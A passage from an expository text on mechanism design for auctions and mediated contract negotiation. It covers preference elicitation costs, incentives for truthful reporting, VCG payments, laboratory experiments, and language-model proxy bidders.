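The figures are for auctions with many complex bidders. The bidder in the second row has several lists of item prices and values each bundle by whichever list gives the highest total.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 24 items in a grid of four rows and six columns. Each of the four complex bidders wants items from its own row, and each of the six simple bidders wants every item in one column. Each complex bidder is satisfied with certain sets of columns, but the only set that suits all four is columns 5 and 6. An auctioneer that learns this can give those two columns to the complex bidders and the other four to simple bidders. Otherwise it has to break up many more columns or leave the complex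 bidders with little.

In large versions of this example, each complex bidder has exponentially many acceptable sets, so the auctioneer can't find the one they have in common without an enormous amount of communication. The difficulty comes from coordinating the complex bidders' choices, since they never compete with each other for an item. The parties to a contract face a similar problem when they must find one set of clauses that suits them all.

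### How much elicitation saves on average

The worst case may be rare. Conen and Sandholm proposed that an auctioneer list all allocations that might still be best and ask bidders questions to shorten the list. If a bidder values a bundle at 10, for example, the auctioneer can infer that any part of that bundle is worth at most 10 to that bidder. The auctioneer removes an allocation after proving that another is at least as good.

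Hudson and Sandholm tested this on randomly generated preferences. With two bidders and ten items, full reports contain 2,046 values. An auctioneer that asked for values at random, skipping only those it could already infer, needed almost all of them. But an auctioneer that asked only about bundles a bidder might still receive needed 361 on average, or about 18%. This share fell as the number of items grew.

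Conen and Sandholm's own rule for choosing value queries did much worse. The auctioneer asked about the bidder and bundle that appeared together in the most remaining allocations. Depending on how ties were broken, the auctioneer had to ask for either every value or about half of them. Asking in rounds therefore doesn't guarantee less disclosure, since a sensible-looking rule can lead the auctioneer to ask for every value.

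Comparison queries reduced the effort a little further. If comparing two options takes a tenth as much effort as working out a value, alternating between the two kinds of query reduced the average effort for ten items from 361 units to 324. Hudson and Sandholm also let bidders give rough upper and lower limits on their values and tighten them only when necessary. With eight items, working out every value exactly would have taken 1,020 units of effort. Using rough limits took 230, or 172 when combined with comparisons.

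Even when the share of values that bidders must disclose falls, the number can still be very large. If the share fell to 1% for 30 items, two bidders would have to give more than 20 million values in total. The averages also come from only ten runs per setting, and the preferences were artificial because real bidders' complete valuations weren't available.

A bigger problem for negotiators is that these savings depend on *free disposal*, the assumption that an extra item never makes a bidder worse off. Without it, the value of one bundle places no limit on the value of another. Hudson and Sandholm point out that an auctioneer using only value queries would then have to ask for every value, since any it left out might be extremely high. Contracts don't have free disposal. Party 1, for example, values AC at 8 but ABC at only 7.

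A mediator can get around this by asking each party to name its favourite contracts in order, with their values. Party 1 would name AC at 8, ABC at 7 and AB at 4. Party 2 would name AB at 4, and the mediator could then ask it to value ABC and AC, which it values at 2 and −1. The totals are 9 for ABC, 8 for AB and 7 for AC. Every other contract is worth at most 4 to each party, so its total can't exceed 8. The mediator therefore needs only six values, instead of fourteen, to prove that ABC is best.

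Hudson and Sandholm tested a similar method for auctions. The share of questions it needed also fell towards zero as they added items, but it rose with the number of bidders. They consider such questions somewhat unrealistic, because a bidder would probably have to value and sort all its bundles to answer them. The party would then disclose less to the mediator but do nearly as much work.

If the centre only has to be right most of the time, it may need very little information. Segal gives an example in which two parties each approve of a small random selection of contracts. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰ possible contracts, as with 50 yes-or-no clauses, and each party approves of about 5,800 of them. The chance that both approve of even one contract is about one in 33 million, so if one party names a contract it approves of, which takes 50 bits, that contract almost certainly has the highest possible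 total value. Finding supporting prices to prove this, even half the time, would take more than 8,000 bits. Segal suggests that this may help explain why firms let a manager decide instead of using prices internally.

Nisan and Segal proved that for some probability distributions of preferences, finding an agreement worth more than a small share of the highest total value takes exponential communication even on average. They don't claim that these distributions are realistic. Results for random preferences therefore depend on which distribution the researchers choose, and none of these distributions comes from measurements of real negotiators.

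### What rounds save compared with a shorter report

The savings look large partly because researchers usually measure them against a list of every bundle or contract. A sealed procedure doesn't need such a list if the preferences have a short description. For example, bidders for a million identical items don't need rounds, because they can report their rounded values all at once.

Rounds have a clear advantage when preferences have no short description but a few well-chosen questions are enough to find an efficient agreement. Segal's best example is matching workers with firms. The aim is a *stable* matching, in which no firm and group of workers would all rather leave their current partners and match with each other. Each worker applies to their favourite firm. Each firm keeps the group it likes best among its applicants and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. This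 continues until no worker has another application to make.

The method works if the firms' preferences are *substitutable*, meaning that if a firm wants to hire a worker, it still does when other applicants drop out. With 10 firms and 20 workers, the method takes fewer than 5,000 bits in total, while a single firm would need about 19 million bits to rank every possible group of workers. Segal notes that even when a firm's preferences are known to be substitutable, the number of bits needed to describe them grows exponentially with the number of workers. A firm that answers in rounds only has to consider the workers who apply.

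A stable matching need not maximize total utility, so this success doesn't contradict Nisan and Segal's theorem. The success also depends on the firms' preferences being substitutable. Clauses that are valuable only in combination are more like the items that make auctions difficult, and no similar guarantee covers them.

For preferences between these extremes, the best evidence comes from simulations, such as the spectrum auctions in which Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues needed only 100 questions per bidder. No theorem guarantees such a result for all preferences. They needed so few questions because the simulated companies' values followed patterns that a program could learn. A negotiator can expect to need similarly few only if the parties' preferences over clauses are as predictable.

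## Whether honest answers pay

All these counts of questions and bits assume that the parties answer honestly. If a party can get a better contract by lying, the centre may find the best agreement for the reported preferences rather than the real ones. Sealed auctions can prevent this with VCG payments, in which each party pays for the loss it causes the others. Most mediators don't handle money, so their designers have looked for other ways to discourage lying.

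### Exaggerated votes

In the negotiations that Klein and colleagues simulated, agents marked their votes as strong or weak, and one agent's strong acceptance outweighed the other's weak rejection. An agent could win more of these disagreements by calling every vote strong. The researchers countered this with a parity rule, which never let either agent get more than three wins ahead of the other. The table gives each agent's utility as a share of its own best, with the total as a share of the highest possible total in brackets:

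| | No parity rule | Parity rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 0.84, 0.84 (0.99) | 0.84, 0.84 (0.98) |
| Agent 1 exaggerates, agent 2 is honest | 0.93, 0.66 (0.93) | 0.78, 0.81 (0.92) |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81, 0.81 (0.92) | 0.79, 0.79 (0.91) |

Without the parity rule, exaggerating benefits an agent no matter what the other agent does, but if both exaggerate, each gets less than if both were honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between hill-climbers and annealers.

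The three-clause example has the same structure. From a draft containing only C, honest votes lead to ABC. Suppose that party 2 calls every vote strong. Its strong rejection stops the mediator from adding A, and its strong acceptance of B outweighs party 1's weak rejection. The talks move to BC and end there, because any further change would make party 2 worse off and it rejects them all strongly. The table shows where the talks end for each combination, if the mediator doesn't follow up rejected drafts:

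| | Party 2 honest | Party 2 exaggerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 honest | ABC: 7, 2 | BC: −1, 3 |
| Party 1 exaggerates | AC: 8, −1 | C: 1, 1 |

If the parties have a right to refuse the final draft, party 1 would refuse BC, so party 2 would get 0 by exaggerating instead of 2 by being honest. But if the other party exaggerates, an honest party ends up with a draft it has to refuse, whereas it would at least get C by exaggerating too. Each party therefore does best to be honest only if it expects the other to be honest.

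Klein and colleagues tried simpler remedies before the parity rule. A low limit on strong votes threw away useful information, and a high limit let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end. The parity rule works better because it makes wins scarce. An exaggerator's rejections are all strong, so an honest agent can override them only when the mediator happens to follow up a rejected change. This is most likely when the honest agent has voted strongly for the change, so it wins mainly on changes that matter to it. The exaggerator uses many of its wins on changes worth little.

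The researchers found the same pattern when agents exaggerated at random or only near the end, and concluded that honesty is the dominant strategy. Their simulations support only the narrower claim that honesty does better on average than these particular lies. An agent might still gain by calling only its most important votes strong, or by rejecting a small improvement in the hope of a better proposal. The parity rule also needs a long negotiation to work. In the three-clause example, party 2 gets from C to BC by winning a single disagreement, which a limit of three would allow.

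### Selective and inflated bids

Parties can also manipulate a mediator that looks for overlaps between their bids. *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations* (Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues, 2010) simulated six parties negotiating over six issues. Each party chose how to weigh a bid's value against its size. Larger bids cover more contracts, so they are more likely to overlap with the other parties' bids.

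A party did best by considering only value and leaving the others to compromise. In one moderately complex setting, a single party that did this got 54% more than if it had bid like the rest, and with a different method of choosing bids it got about twice as much. If a second party did the same, the negotiations failed. When all six did it, the negotiations failed in all but the simplest settings, leaving everyone with nothing.

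None of these parties lied, so checking their honesty would not have helped. Instead, the researchers had the mediator score the bids itself and favour parties whose bids covered many contracts. This removed the reward for selfish bidding, but in one setting where the parties had been bidding cooperatively, the product of their utilities fell from 96% of the best possible to 73%. In the most complex setting, the product rose from 33% to 63% because fewer negotiations failed.

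A party could also gain by lying about the value of its bids. In moderately complex settings, a party that multiplied the values of its best half or quarter of bids by 10,000 got between 35% and 51% more. Inflating all of its bids was pointless, because they competed only with one another for the mediator's attention. With one of the two bidding methods, the negotiations failed when a party inflated only its best eighth.

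The most effective remedy was to rescale each party's bids to a fixed range. Suppose a party values three bids at 90, 50 and 10, and the mediator rescales them to run from 1 to 2. Honest bids become 2, 1.5 and 1. If the party inflates the first to 900,000, the rescaled bids are 2, just over 1, and 1. The party can still make its second choice look almost as bad as its third, but its favourite never counts for more than twice as much as its worst bid. In the simulations, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues found that the expected gain from inflating bids became negligible. However, rescaling also removes real differences in how much the parties have at stake.

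### Reporting utilities without payments

A mediator could also ask both parties for their full utilities and choose the contract itself. Vo and Padgham (2007), in *Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations Based on Multi-criteria Decision Making*, show how easily this can go wrong when there is only one issue. Suppose that it has four possible answers, and that each party gives its favourite a utility of 1:

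| | W | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Party 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A mediator that maximises the sum of the parties' utilities would choose X or Y. But if party 1 claims that Z is worth 1 and everything else 0, the mediator chooses Z, and party 2 gets its worst outcome. The same lie works if the mediator maximises the product of the utilities or the lower of the two. Party 1 doesn't need to know what party 2 wants. If both parties lie this way and the mediator maximises the sum, W and Z tie. A random choice between them gives each party 0.7 on average, compared with 0.8 for a random choice between X and Y.

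With several independent issues, a party that overstates one has to understate others. Vo and Padgham state that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided that no issue matters more to a party than all its other issues combined. This can fail if a party can guess the other's priorities. Suppose that the parties want opposite answers on three issues, and each has 100 points to divide among them:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
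| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party 1 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Party 2 | 40 | 35 | 25 |

A mediator that maximises the sum of both parties' points gives each issue to the party that puts more points on it. If party 1 reports honestly, it wins only issue 3, which is worth 33 points to it. If it instead reports 0, 50 and 50, it wins issues 2 and 3, which are truly worth 66 points to it.

Vo and Padgham also propose a rule that is harder to manipulate. The mediator picks the efficient contract that gives the better-off party the least. In the example with four answers, this again leads to X or Y if both parties are honest. If party 1 claims that only Z has any value, X and Y appear worse than W for party 2 and no better for party 1. The mediator then has to choose between W and Z, so party 1's average falls from 0.8 to 0.7. According to Vo and Padgham, honesty is an equilibrium under this rule if the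 parties are uncertain about each other's preferences, although total utility is often lower. Their model assumes that the issues are independent, so it doesn't cover contracts like the one over A, B and C.

### Why some lies pay under almost any rule

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that use no payments or random choices and can lead to at least three outcomes. If the parties may rank the outcomes in any order, the only such rule that never rewards a lie is a dictatorship, in which the same party always gets its favourite.

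A dictatorship by party 1 would produce AC, which party 2 would refuse. Party 2 could instead list the contracts it would accept and let party 1 choose among them. If party 2 is honest, party 1 chooses ABC and party 2 gets 2. But if party 2 claims it would accept only AB, party 1 chooses AB and party 2 gets 4.

Yes-or-no votes have the same problem. An honest vote is safe when there are only two possible outcomes, but in a series of votes each answer affects what comes next. Suppose the draft contains only A, and the mediator proposes adding C and then B. Adding C would raise party 2's utility from −2 to −1. If party 2 honestly accepts, the talks get stuck at AC. If it rejects C, both parties accept B and the talks end at AB, which gives party 2 four points.

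The theorem doesn't apply if the designer knows enough about the parties' preferences. Suppose three parties have to agree on a date, and each prefers dates closer to its ideal. If the mediator asks for their ideal dates and chooses the middle one, nobody can gain by lying. Preferences over linked clauses rarely have such a simple pattern. Random choices don't help much, because Gibbard later proved that an efficient rule that uses chance can rule out profitable lies only by letting a randomly chosen party decide.

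Without payments, a mediator can discourage particular lies or take advantage of the parties' uncertainty about each other, but it can't guarantee that honesty is always best.

### Payments and the right to walk away

VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy, but they can require a party to pay even when it gets nothing, which is a problem if parties are free to walk away.

If party 2 would lose 20 points from any contract, the centre would choose no deal. Without party 2, it would have chosen AC, which is worth 8 to party 1, so party 2 would owe 8 for blocking it. Party 2 would rather stay out of the procedure, since no contract can bind it without its consent.

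To see what it would cost to keep such a party at the table, consider the general form of these payments. Party 2 receives party 1's reported utility for the chosen contract, minus a charge h that depends only on party 1's report. Party 2's own utility plus this payment comes to

total utility − h.

The VCG charge in the example is 8. If party 2 would lose from every contract, there is no deal and the total is 0, so party 2's net is −h. It will then take part only if h is zero or less. The centre can't charge more when party 2 has other preferences, because h would then depend on party 2's report, which would give party 2 a reason to lie.

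The real party 2, which values ABC at 2, must therefore face a charge of zero or less, so it nets at least the total of 9. By the same reasoning, so does party 1. Together they need 18, but the contract produces only 9, so the centre has to add 9. It pays party 1 the 2 points that ABC is worth to party 2, and pays party 2 the 7 that ABC is worth to party 1. With n parties, the subsidy is n − 1 times the total. Lahaie and Parkes (2008) note in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* that, under a technical condition on the possible preferences, no other payments can make honesty a dominant strategy and the outcome always efficient.

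Segal points out that this scheme gives all the parties a common interest in the highest total, as if they were a team. However, they can also gain at the centre's expense by overstating their values together. If both parties claimed that ABC was worth 100, the centre would pay them 200 in total.

The problem remains even if honesty only has to be each side's best choice on average, given what it believes about the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller are unsure whether a worthwhile trade exists, no procedure meeting this weaker standard can always find such a trade when there is one, do without outside money and leave both willing to take part. Their theorem assumes that each side's value could be anywhere in a range and that the two ranges overlap. Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller shows the same difficulty with only four possible pairs of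 values.

The parties can avoid a subsidy by accepting some missed deals. For example, the mediator could offer them ABC with a payment of 2.5 from party 1 to party 2, and let each say yes or no. The offer needs no outside money, and neither party has a reason to lie, because the only alternative is no deal. But the mediator has to choose the offer before it knows the parties' preferences, so they might turn it down even when a different contract would have suited them both.

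### Honesty when others can react

Parties that negotiate in rounds may be able to change their answers because of what they have heard, which is impossible in a sealed auction. This weakens the guarantee that honest answers are in a party's interest, even if the payments are the same.

Suppose that the centre uses VCG payments in the three-clause example, but party 1 reports first and party 2 hears the report. Party 2 has decided to claim that AB is worth 100 if party 1 reports that AC is worth exactly 8, and to answer honestly otherwise. If party 1 honestly reports 8, party 2's claim leads the centre to choose AB, and party 1 gets 4 and pays nothing. If party 1 instead says that AC is worth 7.9, party 2 answers honestly, the centre chooses ABC, and party 1 gets 7 and pays 2. Party 1 does better by lying, with a net 5 instead of 4, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

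Party 2's plan is strange, though, because party 2 loses a point by inflating its value for AB, just as in the sealed version. If party 2 always answers honestly, party 1 can't gain by lying, whatever party 2's preferences are. This weaker guarantee is an *ex post equilibrium*. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, define it as one where honesty is each party's best strategy even if that party knows the others' preferences, as long as the others are honest too.

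According to Lahaie and Parkes, any procedure has this property if honest answers lead to an efficient allocation and VCG payments. Such procedures include several auctions that run in rounds, such as the one by Parkes and Ungar. The clock auctions that governments use to sell spectrum don't qualify, because their winners pay core-selecting prices.

The difference between the two guarantees matters most when a party might accept a loss to punish a rival, perhaps because they will meet again in later deals. Otherwise, an auction in rounds with VCG payments protects honest parties almost as well as a sealed one, and much better than votes or rankings can without payments.

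### The extra communication that incentives require

Procedures in rounds can reach an efficient outcome without the parties revealing much about themselves, but the centre may then know too little to work out the payments. Fadel and Segal show this with a procedure for selling one object in which person 1 reports a value and person 2 then says who should get the object.

If person 1 wins and pays the value they reported, they have a reason to report less. To make honesty worthwhile, the price must be close to the object's value to person 2, which person 2 never reported. Fadel and Segal prove that no payments can make honesty an ex post equilibrium in this procedure, and that any procedure that does make it one requires more bits of communication.

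When the aim is the highest total value, giving parties a reason to answer honestly can take little extra communication. After finding the best contract, the centre can ask each party how much that contract is worth to it, then pay each party the sum of the others' answers. This adds only one number per party but requires the large subsidy described above. VCG payments avoid the subsidy, but they require running the procedure again without each party in turn, which multiplies the communication by roughly the number of parties.

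Lahaie and Parkes asked whether a centre could verify the payments with less information. They found that no extra information is needed when there is one unit of each item and each bidder wants only one item. With several units of each item, they found cases in which repeating the procedure is close to the best possible method. Two parties negotiating a contract need to provide very little extra information, because each only has to report its values for the chosen contract and for its own favourite, although finding that favourite may still be hard.

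For goals other than the highest total, incentives can cancel out the communication saved by asking in rounds. Fadel and Segal describe a manager with a private goal and an expert who knows how to achieve many different goals. The quickest way is for the manager to state the goal and the expert to say how to reach it, but an expert with their own goals can then steer the manager towards a different result. The expert will be honest only if they don't know what the manager wants, and then they have to explain almost everything they know, which Fadel and Segal prove takes exponentially more communication. A mediator who passed on questions without stating the goal wouldn't solve the problem, because a well-chosen question would reveal it.

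The increase in communication is at most exponential. The centre can ask each party for a complete plan of how it would answer in every situation, and work out the result from those plans. For a procedure of b bits, the plans take at most 2ᵇ − 1 bits in total, or 1,023 bits for a ten-bit procedure. With the complete plans, the centre can calculate suitable payments whenever any exist.

Fadel and Segal's example with the manager concerns honesty that pays on average. In 2009, they didn't know whether the increase could be that large for ex post equilibrium. Babaioff, Blumrosen and Schapira (2013), in *The Communication Burden of Payment Determination*, proved that calculating payments can multiply communication by the number of parties. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations from Notions of Selfishness*, settled the question by constructing a goal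 for which the increase is exponential, even with two parties. They also found a goal for which making honesty a dominant strategy takes exponentially more communication than making it an ex post equilibrium, which is a good reason to accept ex post equilibrium, the weaker guarantee, in some procedures that run in rounds.

### When the parties know each other's preferences

Sometimes the parties know each other well and only the centre is in the dark. Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, designed a procedure for three or more such parties. It always leads to a contract that no other contract would improve on for everyone, provided that the parties reach an equilibrium. It has three stages:

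1. Three of the parties each name a contract. If they name the same one and nobody objects, the centre adopts it.
2. If one party objects, it proposes another contract.
3. The centre shows this proposal to the others among the original three, without saying who made it, and asks which parties should be allowed to make it. They have to name at least one. If their answers match and include the objector, the centre adopts the proposal. If their answers match but leave the objector out, the first contract stands.

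Further rules deal with several objections at once and with answers that don't match.

If the first contract is efficient, every alternative leaves at least one party no better off. The others can name that party as the proposer, and it has no reason to propose the alternative, so no objection succeeds. If some alternative is better for everyone than the first contract, the parties in the third stage must still let somebody propose it, and whoever they name will want to.

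The parties have to send very little information because the centre hears about only one proposal. With three parties and 50 yes-or-no clauses, Segal's formula gives at most 274 bits. A one-stage procedure that could lead to any of the efficient contracts would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, because the parties would have to say in advance who may propose each alternative.

This large saving depends on the parties knowing each other's preferences. Segal notes that when preferences are private, extra stages don't remove the need to reveal supporting prices or budget sets. The procedure also doesn't suit parties who can walk away, because it works only for goals that allow any contract ranked first by all parties but one, even if the remaining party would prefer no deal.

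## What effort and trust each design asks of the parties

An honest party can still give wrong answers, because it may not know exactly what it wants or how to put a number on it. It also has to trust whoever collects the answers. Theorists usually assume away both problems, so evidence about them has to come from experiments and real auctions.

### Whether people can report what they want

Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested a full-report system on 132 students at the Wharton business school. Wharton students may have hundreds of millions of possible schedules in a term, too many to rank one by one. In the experiment, each student built a schedule of five courses from a list of 25, and each course had three to five seats.

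The students gave courses values from 1 to 100 and could add or subtract points for any pair. Their reports therefore had the same form as the polynomials for clauses A, B and C, but without terms for groups of three. A computer gave everyone almost the same budget of artificial money, looked for prices at which the courses would roughly fill, and bought each student the best schedule they could afford. The students also used Wharton's existing system, in which they bid points on single courses and then traded seats.

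To check the reports, Budish and Kessler showed each student up to 19 pairs of complete schedules and asked which schedule in each pair they preferred. The answers contradicted the reports in 15.6% of 1,661 comparisons, but in only 7.9% of those where the student had a strong preference. Three quarters of the students contradicted their own report at least once.

Students found exact values harder to report than rankings. Suppose one schedule contains a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th choices, and another contains the 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. If the courses don't affect each other's value, the ranking alone shows that the first schedule is better. But comparing choices 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 with choices 3 to 7 requires information about how much more the student likes some courses than others. Errors were 21 percentage points more common in the second kind of comparison, and still 15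 points more common after the researchers allowed for how close the two schedules were in reported value.

Students also made little use of the adjustments for pairs. The 25 courses form 300 pairs, but the average student adjusted about one and more than half adjusted none. Perhaps few courses affected each other's value, or perhaps students overlooked the pairs that did. Overlooking pairs would be a serious problem for contracts with many linked clauses.

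The table shows how many students did better under each system, first according to their reports and then according to their direct comparisons. The remaining students had no clear preference or did equally well under both.

| Measure | New system better | Old system better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own schedule, by reports | 79 | 35 |
| Own schedule, by direct comparison | 56 | 42 |
| Less envy of others' schedules, by reports | 35 | 4 |
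| Less envy of others' schedules, by direct comparison | 40 | 23 |

Reporting mistakes therefore erased much, but not all, of the new system's lead. The 56 to 42 result is weak evidence on its own, because chance would produce a lead at least that large about 9% of the time. But more students preferred the new system in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were ties. Wharton introduced the system in 2013, and the share of students who called course allocation effective rose from 24% to 53%. The students in the experiment had only ten minutes to report their preferences and knew they wouldn't receive the schedules, so people with more at stake might make fewer mistakes.

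Direct comparisons can also be wrong. Budish and Kessler asked students twice whether they preferred their schedule from the new system or the old one. Of the 115 students whose two schedules differed, 17 changed their answer, though some may have liked both equally, since the question didn't allow a tie. A single mistake can make a mediator that relies on comparisons discard a good contract. In the example with clauses A, B and C, if party 2 wrongly says it prefers AC to ABC while the mediator is building the frontier from rankings, the mediator discards ABC, the contract with the highest total.

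People may misreport their preferences even when honesty would serve them best. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* examines applicants who ranked study places, some of which came with funding. Some applicants ranked an unfunded place above the funded place in the same programme, a mistake found in 137 of the 704 lists where it was possible. Rules that reward honesty therefore work only if the parties understand and believe them.

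### Bidding on packages in the laboratory

*Multi-Object Auctions with Package Bidding* (Chen and Takeuchi, 2008) compared a sealed auction using VCG payments with an auction in rounds designed to reach the same payments. Three bidders competed for four items, which form 15 packages. Each student bid against two computer programs in most sessions and against two other students in the rest.

| | Sealed auction | Auction in rounds |
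| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and quiz | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Session against programs | about 1 hour for 10 auctions | about 2 hours for 10 auctions |
| Session among students | about 1 hour for 10 auctions | 2.5 hours for 3 or 5 auctions |

An auction in rounds among students took roughly 22 to 36 minutes, while a sealed one took three or four, not counting the instructions and quiz. The researchers thought they could not run sessions much longer than two and a half hours without tiring the students, even with only four items.

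In the sealed auction, students would have done best to bid their true value for every package. The computer displayed all 15 values, so they only had to copy them. Even so, no package received a bid from every student. Most students who bid on a package offered its true value or less. A company has to work out its values first, so it would probably leave out more packages.

The 2008 draft reports that the two auctions were equally efficient, although the auction in rounds found the best allocation more often. According to the abstract of the published version, *Multi-object auctions with package bidding*, the auction in rounds was significantly more efficient. The extra time may therefore have led to a better result. But the items hardly affected each other's value, since two items worth 10 each were worth at most 21.6 together. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where combinations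 matter a lot.

Even when an auction runs in rounds, bidders often consider only a few packages that they picked early. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, tested three auction designs that governments had used or considered for selling spectrum. In all three, this habit caused more inefficiency than the bidders' strategies or the auction rules.

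Rounds also take people away from other work, as the companies in Canada's 108-round auction found. Mediated negotiation can take just as much time. If a lawyer spent two minutes on each of the roughly 800 proposals in Klein and colleagues' annealing simulations, voting on them all would take almost 27 hours. The lawyer would also have to remember how the 100 clauses affected one another.

### A mediator that asks for rankings

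A mediator can reduce this effort by asking for rankings instead of numbers. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) describes a program that has each party rank the issues by importance and then rank the possible answers to each issue.

The researchers first compared ranking with numerical reports, using 24 pairs of students who played an employer and a job applicant. One student in each pair gave rankings, while the other divided 100 points among the issues and assigned numbers to the answers. Ranking took 3 minutes 32 seconds on average, and assigning numbers took 5 minutes 6 seconds. Students rated ranking as easier, at 8.9 out of 10 against 7.5. They also felt their rankings were slightly more accurate, but the researchers had no independent check, such as the pairs of schedules that Budish and Kessler used.

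AutoMed still needs numbers to compare whole contracts, so it estimates them from the rankings. It assumes that the possible answers to an issue are equally far apart. If there are three possible salaries, for example, the lowest scores 0, the middle one ½ and the highest 1. The program then multiplies each score by the importance of the issue. The table applies this to two job offers from the paper, with the importance of each issue in brackets:

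| Issue | Offer 1 | Offer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary (5) | middle: 2.5 | highest: 5 |
| Pension (3) | best: 3 | middle: 1.5 |
| Promotion (3) | best: 3 | best: 3 |
| Company car (2) | none: 0 | none: 0 |
| Working hours (1) | second of four: 0.67 | worst: 0 |
| Total | 9.17 | 9.5 |

Under this rule, the program would predict that the applicant prefers offer 2. Chalamish and Kraus reach the opposite answer because they give the middle pension no points, which contradicts their own formula. The prediction is also fragile, because offer 1 would be better if the applicant considered the middle salary 60% as good as the highest instead of 50%. The program also scores each issue separately and adds the scores, so it can't represent a party that likes clause A only if clause B is in the contract too.

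While the parties exchange offers, AutoMed searches for efficient contracts that each party prefers to the other's latest offer, and chooses the one with the best combined position in their rankings. Given the true rankings in the three-clause example, it would favour AB, which is third for party 1 and first for party 2, over ABC, which is second for party 1 but only joint third for party 2. If the parties settle on a contract that seems inefficient, AutoMed suggests a better one, which either party can refuse.

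In a second test, 82 students played Britain and Zimbabwe negotiating a tobacco treaty with five issues and 432 possible contracts. All 21 pairs with AutoMed reached a full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 pairs without it. They took about 12 minutes instead of 17. Seven pairs accepted a contract that AutoMed had proposed. Students playing Britain, the stronger side, rated their satisfaction at 7.9 out of 10 with AutoMed and 6.65 without it, while those playing Zimbabwe gave 6.7 and 6.6.

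This is good evidence that a mediator can help people reach an agreement in time. It doesn't show that the agreement is Pareto-efficient, because Chalamish and Kraus measured only speed and satisfaction. They also assigned the students their preferences and entered the rankings into AutoMed, so the test didn't cover the difficult step of finding out what people want.

### Language models as go-betweens

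Another way to reduce the effort is to let people describe what they want in ordinary language and have a program turn the description into bids. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested this with language models, which are programs that generate text. Each bidder has a *proxy*, a program that bids on its behalf. The auction then repeats three steps:

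1. Each proxy submits XOR bids based on what it knows so far.
2. The auctioneer works out the best allocation for those bids, along with prices.
3. Each proxy decides whether its bidder would be satisfied. If it isn't sure, it can ask the bidder a value query or a demand query and update the bids.

The researchers simulated auctions of six items, such as tablets and headphones, among three bidders. The table shows roughly how many exchanges each bidder needed with its proxy before the auction reached 75% of the highest total value:

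| Type of proxy | Exchanges |
| --- | --- |
| Standard learning program, with no language model | 10 |
| Language model that only asks value and demand queries | 10 |
| Language model that also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
| The same, starting with one open question | 2 |

The language model saved time only when it guessed values it had not asked about. An open question improves these guesses because one answer can apply to many bundles. For example, a bidder who wants a tablet for drawing probably also values a stylus, but only in bundles that include a tablet. A proxy that guesses too high could make its bidder pay too much, so the proxies reduced every guess by a quarter.

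Guesses are less useful for finding the best allocation. A combined proxy, which started with the language model and later switched to the standard program, eventually reached the highest total. But it needed about ten more exchanges than the standard program to learn a bidder's values exactly.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played both the proxies and the bidders in these tests, so the bidders may have been easier for the proxies to predict than real people would be. The researchers checked that a Google model assigned similar values from the same descriptions of the bidders. This shows that the descriptions were clear, but real people may describe their own wishes less clearly. Newer models may make better proxies, but only tests with people can show how well they understand people.

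The simulated bidders also had a fixed value for each of the 64 possible bundles before the auction. They answered truthfully, never got tired and never changed their minds about what they wanted. Real people differ from such bidders in ways that can change the results. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, in *Ascending prices and package bidding*, found that simulations mispredicted some auctions because people chose packages differently from the simulated bidders.

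### What each design reveals, and to whom

A party may be able to answer every question and still not want to. The designs differ in who learns the answers:

| Design | What the centre learns | What the other parties learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed auction | Every full report, all at once | The result and their own payments |
| Mediator with a single draft | Each party's reaction to every draft | The drafts, and sometimes the votes |
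| Mediator with queries | A growing collection of answers | Any proposals the mediator shows them |
| Auction in rounds | What each bidder wants at each price | Price changes, which reveal competing demand |

With only two parties, confidential answers are easy to guess. If party 1 accepts a change and the mediator drops it, party 1 can usually tell that party 2 rejected it. The payments in a sealed auction also reveal information. In the three-clause example, party 1 pays 2 under VCG payments, so it learns that party 2 likes its own favourite contract 2 points more than ABC.

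Such leaks can be expensive. Hwang discusses large investors who look for trading partners through a private platform. If other traders learn that a fund needs to sell many shares, they can sell first and push the price down. Each answer to the platform's questions could reveal the fund's plans before it has traded.

One remedy is to ask vaguer questions. In Hwang's simulations, a platform that asked about packages of particular shares reached 97.3% of the highest total. It reached only 88.9% when it asked about baskets that investors described partly by their exposure to broad market movements. Hwang then subtracts a cost for disclosure:

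adjusted efficiency = efficiency − c × L,

where L is how much the messages reveal, from 0 to 1, and c is the cost of revealing everything, as a share of the highest total. The published results imply that L is about 0.94 for packages of particular shares and 0.45 for baskets. The baskets are therefore better when c is above

(0.973 − 0.889) / (0.94 − 0.45) ≈ 0.17.

The vaguer questions are worthwhile if full disclosure would cost investors more than about 17% of the highest total. But Hwang assumes these disclosure costs instead of measuring them, so the simulations can't show which kind of question is better for real investors.

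### Whether the parties can check the centre

The parties also need to trust the centre to follow its own rules. Suppose Parkes's three bidders, who value an item at 10, 8 and 6, submit sealed bids and the winner has to pay the second-highest bid. The auctioneer could claim that this bid was 9.9 and charge the winner that instead of 8. The winner knows only its own bid, so it can't detect the lie.

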